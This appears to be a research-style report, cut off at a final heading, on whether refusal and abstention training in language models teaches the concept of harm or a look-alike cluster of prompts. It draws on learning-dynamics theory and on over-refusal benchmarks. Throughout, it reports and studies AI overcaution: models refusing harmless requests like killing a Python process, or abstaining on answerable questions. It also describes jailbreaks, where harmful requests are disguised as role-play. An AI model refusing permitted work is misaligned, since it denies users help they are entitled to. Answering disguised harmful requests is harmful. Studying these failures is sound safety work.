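# Does training a language model to refuse or abstain teach the intended concept or a nearby cluster of prompts?

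## What abstention training is and what it could teach

Abstention training teaches a language model to decline to answer, whether because a request is harmful or because the model has no reliable answer. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) call it safety refusal when a model declines a harmful request, which it may be able to carry out. They call it epistemic abstention when a model declines because evidence is missing, a premise is false or it lacks the knowledge. In *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) treat both as a single decision. Their system scores how answerable a query is, how confident the model is in its response, and how well the query and response fit human values. It abstains outright if any of these scores is zero.

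Developers want this training to teach a model three behaviours. The model should refuse plainly harmful requests. It should also refuse when someone rewords or disguises such a request, for example as a scene in a role-play. If the model refuses the plain request but answers the disguised one, the disguised request is a jailbreak. Finally, the model should say "I don't know" when it does not know.

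### How developers train the three behaviours

The simplest way to train refusal is supervised fine-tuning, which further trains a model that has already learned to write to imitate given responses to given prompts. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed a common recipe, training three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions with helpful responses and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals written by the model GPT-4o. Those 1,000 prompts had to represent everything the trainers meant by harm. After training, the two larger models refused more than 90% of harmful test prompts.

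Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that such training minimises as a weighted sum:

L = α · Σ ℓ(harmful prompt, refusal) + (1 − α) · Σ ℓ(harmless prompt, helpful answer)

The loss ℓ is small when the model gives the desired response a high probability, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight on safety. The formula has no term for harm, so harm affects training only through somebody's choice of which prompts to pair with refusals.

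In reward training, the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The grader may be a fixed rule or a second model trained on people's preferences between pairs of responses. OpenAI long rewarded its models for refusing or complying according to the intent the prompt implied. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) reports that models trained this way could fail when users concealed their intent. For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to grading the output. Each response gets a helpfulness score and a safety score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, so a clearly unsafe response gets no reward however helpful it is. The model still has to learn what makes a response unsafe from a finite set of graded responses.

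Developers add disguised harmful requests to the training data so that models learn to refuse those too. The dataset in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) has 262,000 prompts with responses. The prompts include plain harmful requests, harmful requests rewritten as jailbreaks, harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes training a model to respond to a disguised request as it does to the plain one. The researchers put harmful instructions into role-plays, attached adversarial text to them, or hid them in long lists of innocent requests. For each model, they kept the 830 to 1,330 cases where it refused the plain version but answered the disguised one. They also tested harmless prompts that look harmful to check for side effects.

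Admitting ignorance needs a different kind of label, one that depends on the model, because a small model may be unable to answer a question that a large one can. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) therefore put the training questions to the model first and compared its answers with the correct ones. It ended the training text with "I am sure" where they matched and "I am unsure" where they differed. In a variant, an expression of uncertainty replaces the answer. Reward training can serve a similar purpose by giving +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, but *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that this scheme often led models to abstain on every question.

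### Several rules fit the same training data

Xue and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two requests. One asks how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents from an office. The other asks how to get into a filing cabinet and fetch documents from an office legally and securely. Two requests form a matched pair when they are similar in topic and wording but differ in the property that matters.

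Suppose the training data pair the burglary request with a refusal and contain nothing about opening cabinets lawfully. The trainers want the model to decline based on whether a request is harmful, so harm is the target property. But the prompt also mentions an office and documents, contains the word "steal", and asks for steps. Each of these is a proxy feature, which accompanies the target property in the training prompts but is distinct from it. For "I don't know", the target property is that the model cannot answer correctly, and the proxies might be an obscure topic or a style of question on which the model happened to do badly.

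Call a prompt familiar if it looks like the prompts that the trainers paired with refusals. A model could refuse prompts that are harmful, prompts that are familiar, prompts that are either, or only prompts that are both. If harmful prompts in the training set are always familiar and harmless ones never are, all four rules produce the same responses and the same loss, so nothing in the data favours the rule the trainers intended. The question is whether a trained model declines a new prompt because it has the target property or because it shares whatever else the refused training prompts had in common.

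A model can learn to attach refusal to a single word. In one experiment, *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained a model on 256 harmful queries and put an explicit refusal statement only in the responses to queries that contained a chosen word, such as "steal" or "shoot". The model then complied less often with harmless queries containing that word, while its treatment of other queries hardly changed. But every training query was harmful, so the model could predict the refusal statement from the word but not from harmfulness. The experiment therefore doesn't show which feature a model learns when both predict refusal, as they do in ordinary training.

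Training sometimes targets a less clear-cut property than "harm". Yuan and colleagues report that OpenAI's earlier policy on illicit behaviour required models to refuse prompts that sought instructions for wrongdoing or too closely resembled a request for them. Some refusals of harmless prompts were therefore what the trainers had asked for, so they are not evidence that training missed its target.

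### What each rule predicts

The rules differ on prompts that are harmful but unfamiliar, or familiar but harmless. The table shows all four combinations of harm and familiarity, using the filing cabinet for three of them and a question about the weather for the one with neither.

| Request | Harmful? | Familiar look? | If the model learned harm | If the model learned the look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
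| Break into a filing cabinet and steal documents | Yes | Yes | Refuses | Refuses |
| The same theft, disguised in a way that training did not cover | Yes | No | Refuses | Answers |
| Open a filing cabinet lawfully and fetch documents | No | Yes | Answers | Refuses |
| Describe how a hurricane forms | No | No | Answers | Answers |

A test made up of blatantly criminal requests and everyday questions covers only the top and bottom rows, where the predictions agree. It can show that refusal training worked in some sense, but not what the model learned.

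A model that has learned only what harmful prompts look like makes two errors. It refuses the lawful request, which is over-refusal, and it answers the disguised theft. Xue and colleagues observed extreme over-refusal in a model fine-tuned only on harmful prompts, which refused every one of the sanitised versions. Either error alone is weaker evidence that a model has learned the look, because other rules can produce it. A model that refuses anything harmful or familiar will over-refuse but miss no harm, and a model that refuses only what is both harmful and familiar will miss disguised harm but never over-refuse.

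A model that makes both errors may still have learned the concept of harm but judge it poorly, just as a person with a shaky grasp of the law makes mistakes in both directions. Poor judgement should produce errors mainly on hard cases. A model that relies on resemblance to the training prompts should also err on easy ones, such as the lawful filing-cabinet request, because it would refuse harmless requests that resemble those prompts and answer harmful ones that don't.

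Two problems complicate filling in this table by experiment. First, what counts as familiar depends on the training set. Once developers have trained a model on role-play jailbreaks, role-play itself becomes familiar, and the model may begin to refuse innocent fiction. The WildTeaming dataset includes harmless imitations of jailbreaks to prevent this. Second, matched pairs are seldom perfect. The lawful request in the example contains the word "legally", so a model that had only learned to answer whenever that word appears would pass the test. Xue and colleagues also wrote versions without the word, which removes that shortcut.

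The same table applies to questions of knowledge, with "the model cannot answer" in place of "harmful". A model that has learned only what its training questions look like will over-abstain, responding "I don't know" to questions it could have answered correctly, and will make up answers to unfamiliar questions it cannot answer.

### Better discrimination or a lower threshold

The refusal rate on harmful prompts alone does not show whether a model can tell them from harmless ones. The harm gap, which is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on matched harmless ones, measures this difference. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful prompts and 10% of matched harmless ones, and after further training refuses 99% of each. The harm gap has fallen from 80 percentage points to zero because the model no longer tells the two kinds apart, but a test with only harmful prompts would show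 an improvement from 90% to 99%.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate the two effects with signal detection theory, a method for telling how well an observer distinguishes two kinds of case from how readily the observer says "yes". With H for the refusal rate on harmful prompts and F for the rate on harmless ones, they compute

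d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion to a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. A higher d′ means the model better distinguishes prompts it should refuse from those it should answer, while a lower c means it refuses more readily whatever the prompt. A model that refuses 90% of the prompts it should refuse and 10% of those it should answer has a d′ of about 2.56 and a c of 0. If it refuses 99% of both, its d′ is 0 and its c is about −2.33.

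A threshold shift makes a model decline more or less often without making it better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. In the example, however, discrimination collapsed. If d′ had stayed at 2.56 while the model became strict enough to refuse 99% of harmful prompts, it would have refused about 41% of harmless ones. The harm gap would then have shrunk from 80 points to 58 with no loss of discrimination, so the gap is easy to read but does not isolate discrimination either.

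Gupta and Tanwisuth applied these measures to 13 models while varying the system prompt, the instructions a developer puts before the user's message. Average c was 0.302 under instructions to refuse unsafe requests and 0.553 under instructions to answer directly, and the difference was in the same direction for every model. Average d′ was 2.25 under instructions to rely on evidence and 2.46 under instructions to answer, but the direction of such differences varied between models. After accounting for the model and the clarity of the wording, the kind of instruction explained about 29% of the remaining variation in c and 8% of that in d′. The models differed greatly in d′. The experiment varied instructions rather than training, and the three proprietary models were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each, but it shows that refusal rates can rise without a reliable gain in discrimination.

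Developers' own figures should be read with the same care. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its model GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests on hacking, against 59% for the preceding GPT-5.6 Sol. A threshold shift could explain that increase on its own. OpenAI deliberately shifts the threshold for accounts it assesses as higher risk, so that the model refuses a broader range of requests. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes Astra as better than its predecessor both at handling unsafe requests safely and at avoiding needless refusals, and a threshold shift cannot improve both. In the same month, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused but responded badly to harmful single-message requests somewhat more often than its recent predecessors. Either a looser threshold or weaker discrimination could explain that, and telling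 which requires both error rates for both the old and new models.

Results from Gao and colleagues show the same distinction for "I don't know". They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with R-Tuning on a set of general-knowledge questions. On new questions from that set, it abstained 56.8% of the time, mostly where it would have been wrong. It was right on 57% of the questions it still answered, compared with 41% before the training. On a multiple-choice test that it had not trained for, it abstained on 87.8% of questions. Its accuracy on the rest was 84%, compared with 81.7% on the whole test before training, so choosing at random which questions to skip would have done about as well. The model's reluctance to answer spread further than its ability to judge when to answer. If it had learned to abstain only on questions like those in training, it would have abstained little on this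 test.

### Why concept and cluster can coincide

So far, "looks like the training prompts" has meant similarity to a human reader. For the model, similarity depends on how the network represents a prompt. As the network processes a prompt, each layer computes long lists of numbers called activations. We can picture each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Prompts that the network treats as similar lie close together, and a group of them is called a representational cluster. Prompts in a cluster may share a word, a topic, or something as abstract as the purpose of the request.

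Xue and colleagues compared the harmless prompts a trained model refused with those it answered. On average, the refused prompts lay closer in this space to sanitised versions of the model's training prompts. This is what we would expect if refusal spreads through a cluster, but it does not show that closeness caused the refusals. Before refusal training, Lu and colleagues trained a model to push the activations of harmful prompts away from those of prompts that only look harmful. Refusal then spread less to the harmless prompts.

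A concept and a cluster can therefore coincide. If a model's activations group prompts by harm, so that the disguised theft lies with the plain one and the lawful request lies elsewhere, then a model that refuses by cluster is following the concept. If they group prompts by vocabulary or topic, it is following a proxy. Having the right grouping somewhere in the network is not enough, because refusal may depend on something else. Lim and colleagues cite earlier work in which harmfulness and refusal were represented separately inside a model. The main question is how closely the prompts a model declines match those with the target property, especially among prompts unlike its training data. Evidence on this comes from the theory of training, behavioural tests with matched prompts, measurements at successive points in the response, experiments that vary the training, and analyses of activations.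 These analyses include work on the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on prompts it refuses and on prompts it answers.

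## Why training on some prompts changes the answers to others

A language model uses the same parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, for every prompt. A training step that makes it more likely to refuse one request therefore changes its responses to other requests too. Researchers call the study of these side effects learning dynamics. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) uses it to propose an explanation for one kind of made-up answer, in which a fine-tuned model answers question A with phrases or facts from its training response to question B. Lu and colleagues used the same mathematics to estimate how strongly the refusals in the training data will carry over to a new prompt.

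### How a training step on one prompt affects another

Suppose a model takes one training step on prompt x with the desired response y. We want to know how this changes its response to a different prompt, x′. For a single output, such as the first word of the response, the change is

Δ log π(· | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

Here π(· | x′) lists the probability the model gives each possible first word after x′, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size.

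Ren (2025) derives the formula in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*. For a small step, the change in a log-probability is its slope with respect to the parameters times the change in the parameters. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the parameters by −η times the slope of the loss on x. Both slopes pass through the raw scores that the network gives each word before it converts them to probabilities. Splitting the slopes there gives the factors A, K and G. The formula omits an error proportional to η², which is negligible when the step is small enough.

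G(x, y) is the gap between what the model predicts for x and what the trainers want. If the model gives the first word of the desired refusal a probability of 0.1, the entry for that word is −0.9, and the minus sign in the formula means that training raises the word's probability. Once the model refuses x almost every time, G is close to zero and further training on x changes little.

K(x′, x) is the kernel similarity of the two prompts. Each prompt has a table showing how much every parameter affects the score of every word, and K is the product of the two tables. It is large when the same parameters affect both prompts' scores in the same way, and close to zero when the scores depend on different parameters. Two prompts can be similar in this sense without looking alike to a person.

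A(x′) converts changes in scores to changes in log-probabilities. Since probabilities add up to 1, one word's probability can rise only if others fall. Suppose the only options are refusing and answering, and a training step raises the score for refusing x′ by a small amount. The log-probability of refusing rises by a tenth of that amount if the model refused x′ with probability 0.9 before the step, and by nine tenths if it refused with probability 0.1.

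Ren shows this effect in a network that recognises handwritten digits. One training step on a picture of a 4 made the network more likely to label a 9 as a 4, because the two digits look similar. The same step barely changed its predictions for a 0.

For refusal, Lu and colleagues reduce the formula to a short form:

Δ P(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

In words, when a model learns to refuse x, its probability of refusing x′ rises roughly in proportion to the kernel similarity of the two prompts. This formula has no term for harm either. Refusal spreads to prompts that are similar to the training prompts in this sense, whether they are harmful or harmless, which would account for the refusals of sanitised training prompts that Xue and colleagues observed.

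### An example with two features

A very small model shows how this can go wrong and what can repair it. Suppose the model represents a prompt by two numbers. Harm is +1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one. Alarm is +2 for alarming wording and −2 for plain wording, so the model represents wording twice as strongly as harm. It computes

score = w₁ · harm + w₂ · alarm

and refuses if the score is positive. Both weights start at zero, and training adjusts them until the score is +1 for each prompt the model should refuse and −1 for each it should answer.

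The training data contain a harmful, alarming prompt, (1, 2), which the model should refuse, and a harmless, plain one, (−1, −2), which it should answer. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 fit both prompts perfectly, including (1, 0), the rule the trainers want. But each step of gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the features of the training prompt. Both prompts lie on the same line, so the weights can only move in the direction (1, 2), and they end at (0.2, 0.4).

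A harmless but alarming prompt, (−1, 2), now scores −0.2 + 0.8 = +0.6, so the model refuses it. A harmful but plain prompt, (1, −2), scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the model answers it. We would expect both errors from a model that has learned what harmful prompts look like.

Kernel similarity, which in this model is the dot product of the two prompts' features, predicts both scores. The harmful, alarming training prompt has a similarity of 1 + 4 = 5 with itself, 3 with the harmless, alarming prompt and −3 with the harmful, plain one. Dividing the last two similarities by 5 gives the predicted scores, 0.6 and −0.6.

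If we add the harmless, alarming prompt to the training data and label it "answer", only the weights (1, 0) fit all three prompts, so the model has to rely on harm alone. It now also refuses the harmful, plain prompt, although the training data still contain nothing like it.

If we instead keep the original two training prompts but swap the strengths, so that harm is ±2 and alarm is ±1, training gives the weights (0.4, 0.2). The model then treats all four kinds of prompt correctly. The table shows the scores in each case.

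| Prompt | Original data, alarm stronger | One harmless, alarming prompt added | Original data, harm stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming | +1 (refuses) | +1 (refuses) | +1 (refuses) |
| Harmless, alarming | +0.6 (refuses) | −1 (answers) | −0.6 (answers) |
| Harmful, plain | −0.6 (answers) | +1 (refuses) | +0.6 (refuses) |
| Harmless, plain | −1 (answers) | −1 (answers) | −1 (answers) |

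The same training data can teach either the concept or the proxy, depending on which one the model represents more strongly before training. Examples that separate the two can teach the concept even if the model initially represents the proxy more strongly. But real prompts have many features, and examples that separate the concept from certain wording would not stop a model from relying on another proxy, such as whether the prompt asks for instructions.

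The example also shows why a model might refuse a harmless prompt that its training data labelled correctly. Suppose every training step uses all three prompts, with a learning rate of 0.05. After the first step the weights are (0.15, 0.1), and the harmless, alarming prompt scores +0.05. The model leans towards refusing it, despite its label, because the other two prompts have raised the weight on alarm. After the second step the score is negative. Ren found a similar pattern when training networks to classify data in which some labels conflicted with those of similar examples. The prediction for such an example first moved towards its neighbours' label and only later towards its own. If training stops early, or there are few contrasting prompts, the prediction may still follow the neighbours' label.

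### How similar harmful and harmless prompts are in practice

Lu and colleagues measured kernel similarity throughout refusal training. They used 25 harmful prompts and 25 harmless ones that resemble harmful ones, all from the test set XSTest, and 25 ordinary instructions. Computing K in full is impractical for a model with billions of parameters, so they considered only the highest-scoring words at the end of each prompt and a subset of the parameters, such as those in the last few layers. They estimated K by changing these parameters slightly and recording how the scores changed. Then they divided the overall size of K(x′, x) by that of K(x′, x′), as in the division by 5 above.

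The similarity between the harmful prompts and the harmless look-alikes was already high when refusal training began, and it changed little during training. Refusal training did not teach the model to separate the two groups. Lu and colleagues conclude that the similarity came from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to write from large amounts of text.

They also tracked the total probability that the models gave to a list of standard refusals. This probability rose and fell together for a harmless prompt about how to eliminate jobs at a company and a harmful one about "terminating" people the user dislikes. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, it reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of training even for a request to describe how a hurricane forms. For that request, it changed only slightly in the two larger models.

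These measurements fit the theory, but something about the look-alikes other than the similarity might have made the models refuse them. A better test is to change the similarity and repeat the training.

### Separating the prompts before refusal training

Lu and colleagues did this with a contrastive stage, which trains a model to give similar activations to prompts in the same group and different activations to prompts in different groups. One group contained 250 harmless prompts from XSTest that resemble harmful ones, and the other contained 500 harmful prompts. The training acted on a middle layer, kept the later layers fixed, and pushed hardest to separate pairs from different groups that still had similar activations. They then did ordinary refusal training with a different set of harmful prompts.

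The contrastive stage substantially reduced the kernel similarity between harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes, while similarities between other groups changed only slightly. For comparison, Lu and colleagues also trained models without this stage, putting the XSTest look-alikes in the ordinary training data instead. The next table shows the share of harmless look-alikes each model answered, averaged over the four test sets not used in training, and then the share of harmful prompts it responded to safely.

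| Model | Ordinary refusal training | Look-alikes added to the data | Contrastive stage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 77.5% / 72% | 77.5% / 77% | 88.3% / 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% / 95% | 77.5% / 95% | 88.0% / 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 81.8% / 93% | 81.8% / 91% | 91.5% / 91% |

The smallest model improved on both harmless and harmful prompts, which a threshold shift cannot explain. In the larger models, the share of harmless prompts answered rose by 10 to 16 percentage points, while the share of harmful prompts given safe responses fell by one or two points. This is good evidence that the way a model represents prompts before refusal training affects how far refusal spreads.

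The two groups in the contrastive stage came from different datasets, so a model could have learned to separate them by style rather than harm. But a model that had learned only style would probably do badly on harmful prompts from other sources, and the safety results show no large decline.

After this stage, GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, rated the two larger models' responses above those of the ordinarily trained versions in only 46% of comparisons. The stage also lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, from 45% to 39%.

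Lu and colleagues also offer a proof that moving activations apart must reduce kernel similarity, but one step fails because it needs an upper limit on the product of two quantities, which the inequalities in the proof do not provide. The evidence for the link between activations and kernel similarity therefore comes from their measurements.

### Why correct labels may not be enough

In the two-feature example, a single contrasting prompt fully corrected the rule. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, adding look-alikes to the training data did not change the average for two of the three models. The contrast may have been too weak, because XSTest has only 250 of these prompts, little more than 1% of the training data.

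Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, looked for another reason in the gradients. A prompt's gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, that determines how a training step on that prompt changes the parameters. It can be pictured as an arrow with a direction and a length. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gradients of harmful prompts paired with refusals pointed in similar directions. Ten directions accounted for 78% of their total squared length, compared with 29% for harmless prompts paired with helpful answers.

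Refusals tend to use the same phrases, which could produce this pattern whatever the prompts are about. To check, Chen and colleagues attached the same set of refusals to harmless prompts, and the figure was 57%. Shared wording therefore explains much, but not all, of the concentration. After they subtracted the average gradient from each group, the figures were 59% for harmful prompts with refusals, 32% for harmless prompts with refusals and 24% for harmless prompts with helpful answers.

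When many gradients point the same way, their effects add up instead of cancelling out. Proposition 1 in the paper gives a condition under which this combined push makes a model more inclined to refuse a particular harmless prompt. The model's preference for refusing is the margin

m = log p(refusal) − log p(helpful answer)

Let ḡ be the combined gradient of the harmful prompts. Let g be the harmless prompt's gradient when the target is a helpful answer, and g′ its gradient when the target is a refusal. The matrix P keeps only the part of a gradient that lies in the few directions shared by the harmful prompts, and I − P keeps the rest. The overlap between the harmful prompts' push and the harmless prompt's preference for refusal then has two parts:

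S = ⟨P(g′ − g), Pḡ⟩

R = ⟨(I − P)(g′ − g), (I − P)ḡ⟩

The angle brackets stand for multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The sum is positive when the arrows point in broadly the same direction. The condition S > |R| means that the shared directions push the harmless prompt towards refusal by more than the remaining directions could push it back. When this condition holds, a small enough training step on the harmful prompts increases the margin by approximately η(S + R).

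The result follows because S + R is the total overlap, and any positive total increases the margin. Chen and colleagues checked the condition on 200 harmless look-alikes in three models, after each of five rounds of training, and it held for 70% to 84% of them. They then took a training step on the harmful prompts and compared the predicted changes in the margin with the real ones. The rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orderings match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated, was between 0.24 and 0.37. The theory therefore predicts a general tendency, but it poorly predicts which individual prompts a step will affect most.

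### What removing the overlap achieved

Chen and colleagues next fine-tuned the three models on 200 harmful prompts paired with refusals, and on 200 everyday prompts and 100 harmless look-alikes paired with helpful answers. In one version, they removed the shared refusal directions from the gradients of the look-alikes but not from those of the harmful prompts. The full method added contrastive training. The figures below are the shares of harmless look-alikes that the models answered, averaged over five test sets.

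| Model | Before fine-tuning | Plain fine-tuning | Overlap removed | Overlap removed and contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B-it | 71.7% | 76.0% | 82.8% | 85.7% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 61.9% | 85.5% | 87.4% | 90.9% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 60.0% | 84.0% | 86.8% | 89.7% |

Plain fine-tuning brought most of the improvement in the two Llama models. A fifth of its training data was look-alikes with helpful answers, a far larger share than in the experiment by Lu and colleagues. This supports what the two-feature example showed about contrasts in the data. Removing the overlap added another two to three points in these models and almost seven in Gemma. Three people rated Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses to 200 harmless prompts and counted 21.5% as refusals after plain fine-tuning and 10% after the full method.

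A simpler remedy is to give harmful prompts less weight in training. Halving their weight in Llama-2-7B-Chat raised the average share of harmless prompts answered to 87.5%, about the same as removing the overlap did. But it lowered the share of safe responses on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, from 96% to 86%, while removing the overlap left that share at 95%. Reducing the weight mostly made the model less strict, whereas removing the overlap made it better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

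This success supports Proposition 1 only indirectly, because the proposition concerns the push from harmful prompts. The method leaves that push in place and changes what the model learns from harmless prompts. Chen and colleagues give a separate condition under which this should help. Within the shared directions, a step towards the helpful answer must raise the probability of a refusal more than that of the helpful answer. They found that this condition held for 70% to 76% of the harmless prompts. They do not claim that overlapping gradients are the only cause of over-refusal.

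They also retested Lu and colleagues' contrastive stage. It beat plain fine-tuning in only 7 of 15 comparisons on harmless prompts, and the models gave fewer safe responses to harmful ones. Developers had already trained these models to refuse, whereas Lu and colleagues started from models without refusal training, so separating the prompts may work better before a model has learned to refuse.

### Limits of the theory

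The formula describes one small training step, and adding up many steps is easiest if kernel similarities stay roughly constant. Ren makes the weaker assumption that the ranking of which examples influence which stays fairly stable, and found that it did in the digit network after a disorderly early phase. Lu and colleagues found stable averages during refusal training. But *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2026) showed in a toy model that one example's influence on another can peak sharply or even change sign as a network moves from one stage of learning to the next. Measurements taken at the start of training may therefore not hold at the end, especially in long runs that teach a model new distinctions.

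Developers also rarely use plain gradient descent. Chen and colleagues trained with AdamW, a common method. It rescales the step for each parameter separately, so it can reintroduce directions they had removed. They found that only about 4% of the rescaled gradient's length lay in the refusal directions.

Lu and colleagues apply the formula only to the first token (a word or part of a word) of a response, citing earlier work in which the first token largely determined whether a model refused. This restriction matters more for explaining jailbreaks than over-refusal, because a model can begin to comply and then stop, or begin to refuse and then comply. Chen and colleagues use the probability of whole responses, and Ren extends the formula to responses of many tokens.

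The evidence comes from small models. Ren tested the theory on language models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, Lu and colleagues used models with 1.5 to 8 billion, and Chen and colleagues used models with up to 13 billion. Larger models may represent harm more strongly relative to wording, and the two-feature example suggests that the same data would then teach them a better rule. Developers also train larger models on far more varied prompts, and often with rewards rather than by imitation. Reward training can make bad responses less likely as well as good ones more likely, which has its own side effects. Ren and Sutherland explain why a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses can make even the preferred responses less likely if it runs for too long.

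Another problem is that Lu and colleagues measured similarity by the overall size of K, which cannot be negative. A large value shows that two prompts are strongly linked, but not whether training the model to refuse one makes it more or less likely to refuse the other. In the two-feature example, the harmless, alarming prompt has a similarity of 3 with the harmful training prompt, and the harmful, plain prompt has a similarity of −3. Both have size 3, yet training pushes the model to refuse the first and answer the second.

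Kernel similarity may also reflect harm itself, as a cluster of activations can. When harm is the stronger feature in the example, the harmful, alarming training prompt has a similarity of 3 with the harmful, plain prompt and −3 with the harmless, alarming one. Refusal then follows the concept even though it spreads by similarity, so researchers need to know which prompts are similar.

Existing measurements are mixed on how well models' activations separate harmful prompts from harmless look-alikes. In the models that Lu and colleagues tested, the two were close together. They used an algorithm to sort the activations of 550 XSTest prompts into two groups without using the harm labels, and the groups matched those labels less than 76% of the time at every layer. Labelling every prompt harmful would have scored 55%. Harm was therefore not the most obvious division among these prompts, though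 a classifier trained with the labels might have done better. Chen and colleagues plotted the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that harmful prompts and look-alikes were visibly apart at layer 13 but overlapped increasingly in deeper layers. The model's activations therefore contained some information that distinguished the two, even though it refused many of the look-alikes.

Both studies focus on refusals of harmless prompts. The theory also predicts that a model trained to refuse will still answer a disguised harmful request if the request's kernel similarity to the training prompts is low or negative. Researchers could test this by measuring the signed similarity between many disguised requests and the training prompts before training, then checking whether the model answers the requests with the lowest values after training.

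## Harmless prompts that look harmful

If refusal spreads by kernel similarity, a trained model should refuse some harmless prompts that it represents much like harmful ones. Researchers test this by comparing how often a trained model refuses each prompt in a matched pair. The test requires no access to training data or activations, so it works on any released model.

### Questions that anyone can see are harmless

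*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that use the vocabulary of harmful ones, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word that also has a harmless meaning, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Others use a violent word figuratively, apply it to a harmless target such as weeds, or ask about violence in a video game. The set also includes questions about history, definitions of crimes, nonsensical cases of discrimination, and the private details of public figures and fictional characters.

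Each harmful question is a harmless one edited as little as possible to make it clearly unsafe. For example, "kill a Python process" became "kill a person". There are only 200 harmful questions because some serve as the contrast for two harmless ones. Both sets contain much the same alarming words, so a model that relied on those words alone would refuse both at about the same rate.

Three of the researchers read the responses and separated full refusals from partial ones. In a partial refusal, a model might object to killing time at an airport and then suggest ways to do it. The table shows the share of each.

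| Model | Harmless questions refused fully / in part | Harmful questions refused fully / in part |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B), original system prompt | 38% / 21.6% | 99.5% / 0.5% |
| Llama 2 (70B), no system prompt | 14% / 15.6% | 97.5% / 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% / 0.8% | 23.5% / 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% / 9.2% | 87.5% / 9% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% / 2% | 97.5% / 2% |

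Röttger and colleagues blame refusals of harmless prompts on lexical overfitting, in which models react to particular words instead of the meaning of the whole sentence. They suspect that words like "killing" appeared mostly in unsafe contexts in Llama 2's safety training, but they could not check because Meta had not published the data. In this report's terms, alarming vocabulary was a proxy feature.

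Some of the errors fit this explanation well. Without its system prompt, Llama 2 explained how to build a weapon in Minecraft but refused to help a user beat their partner at checkers. The checkers request is too clearly harmless for poor judgement to explain the refusal. Mistral was similarly inconsistent on harmful prompts. With its safety prompt, it refused to justify discrimination against non-binary or Romani people but complied with nearly equivalent requests about trans and disabled people. The harm is the same in each of these requests, so something narrower than harm must have determined the response.

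But alarming words alone cannot explain the refusals. Even Llama 2 with its original system prompt, the worst case in the table, fully refused 99.5% of harmful questions and 38% of harmless ones, a harm gap of 61.5 percentage points. When asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, it declined to give such advice "whether in a video game or in real life". Because the reply mentioned the video game, the refusal looks more like the result of an overly broad rule than of a misunderstood word.

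The system prompt mostly shifted Llama 2's threshold for refusing. When only full refusals are counted, the model's d′ was about 2.9 with the prompt and 3.0 without it. Mistral's safety prompt raised d′ from about 1.7 to 2.5, but the 1.7 is based on only two refused harmless questions.

### Separating harm from wording

XSTest has no harmful questions in plain language, so it cannot show whether a model needs alarming words to refuse. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) tested the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B on all four combinations of harmful or harmless content and alarming or plain wording, with 120 prompts for each. The model refused 100% of harmful prompts with either wording, 59% of harmless prompts with alarming wording and 8% of harmless prompts with plain wording.

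Harm therefore mattered more than wording, but the model still refused most of the harmless prompts that sounded alarming. Over-refusal alone does not show that a model lacks the concept of harm. A model that relied only on alarming words would have answered the harmful prompts written in plain language, and this one refused them all. It behaved most like a model following the rule "refuse anything harmful or familiar".

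The size of the wording effect is uncertain. The harmless prompts with alarming wording came from XSTest and those with plain wording from a general collection of instructions, so the two groups differ in more than vocabulary, and Kwon treats the measured effect as an upper bound. The harmful prompts all came from AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, and Kwon sorted them by whether they contained words from a fixed list. A request with none of those words can still resemble the model's training prompts in topic or phrasing, so the experiment rules out dependence on the listed words but not on other proxies.

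### Harder prompts and the trade-off between models

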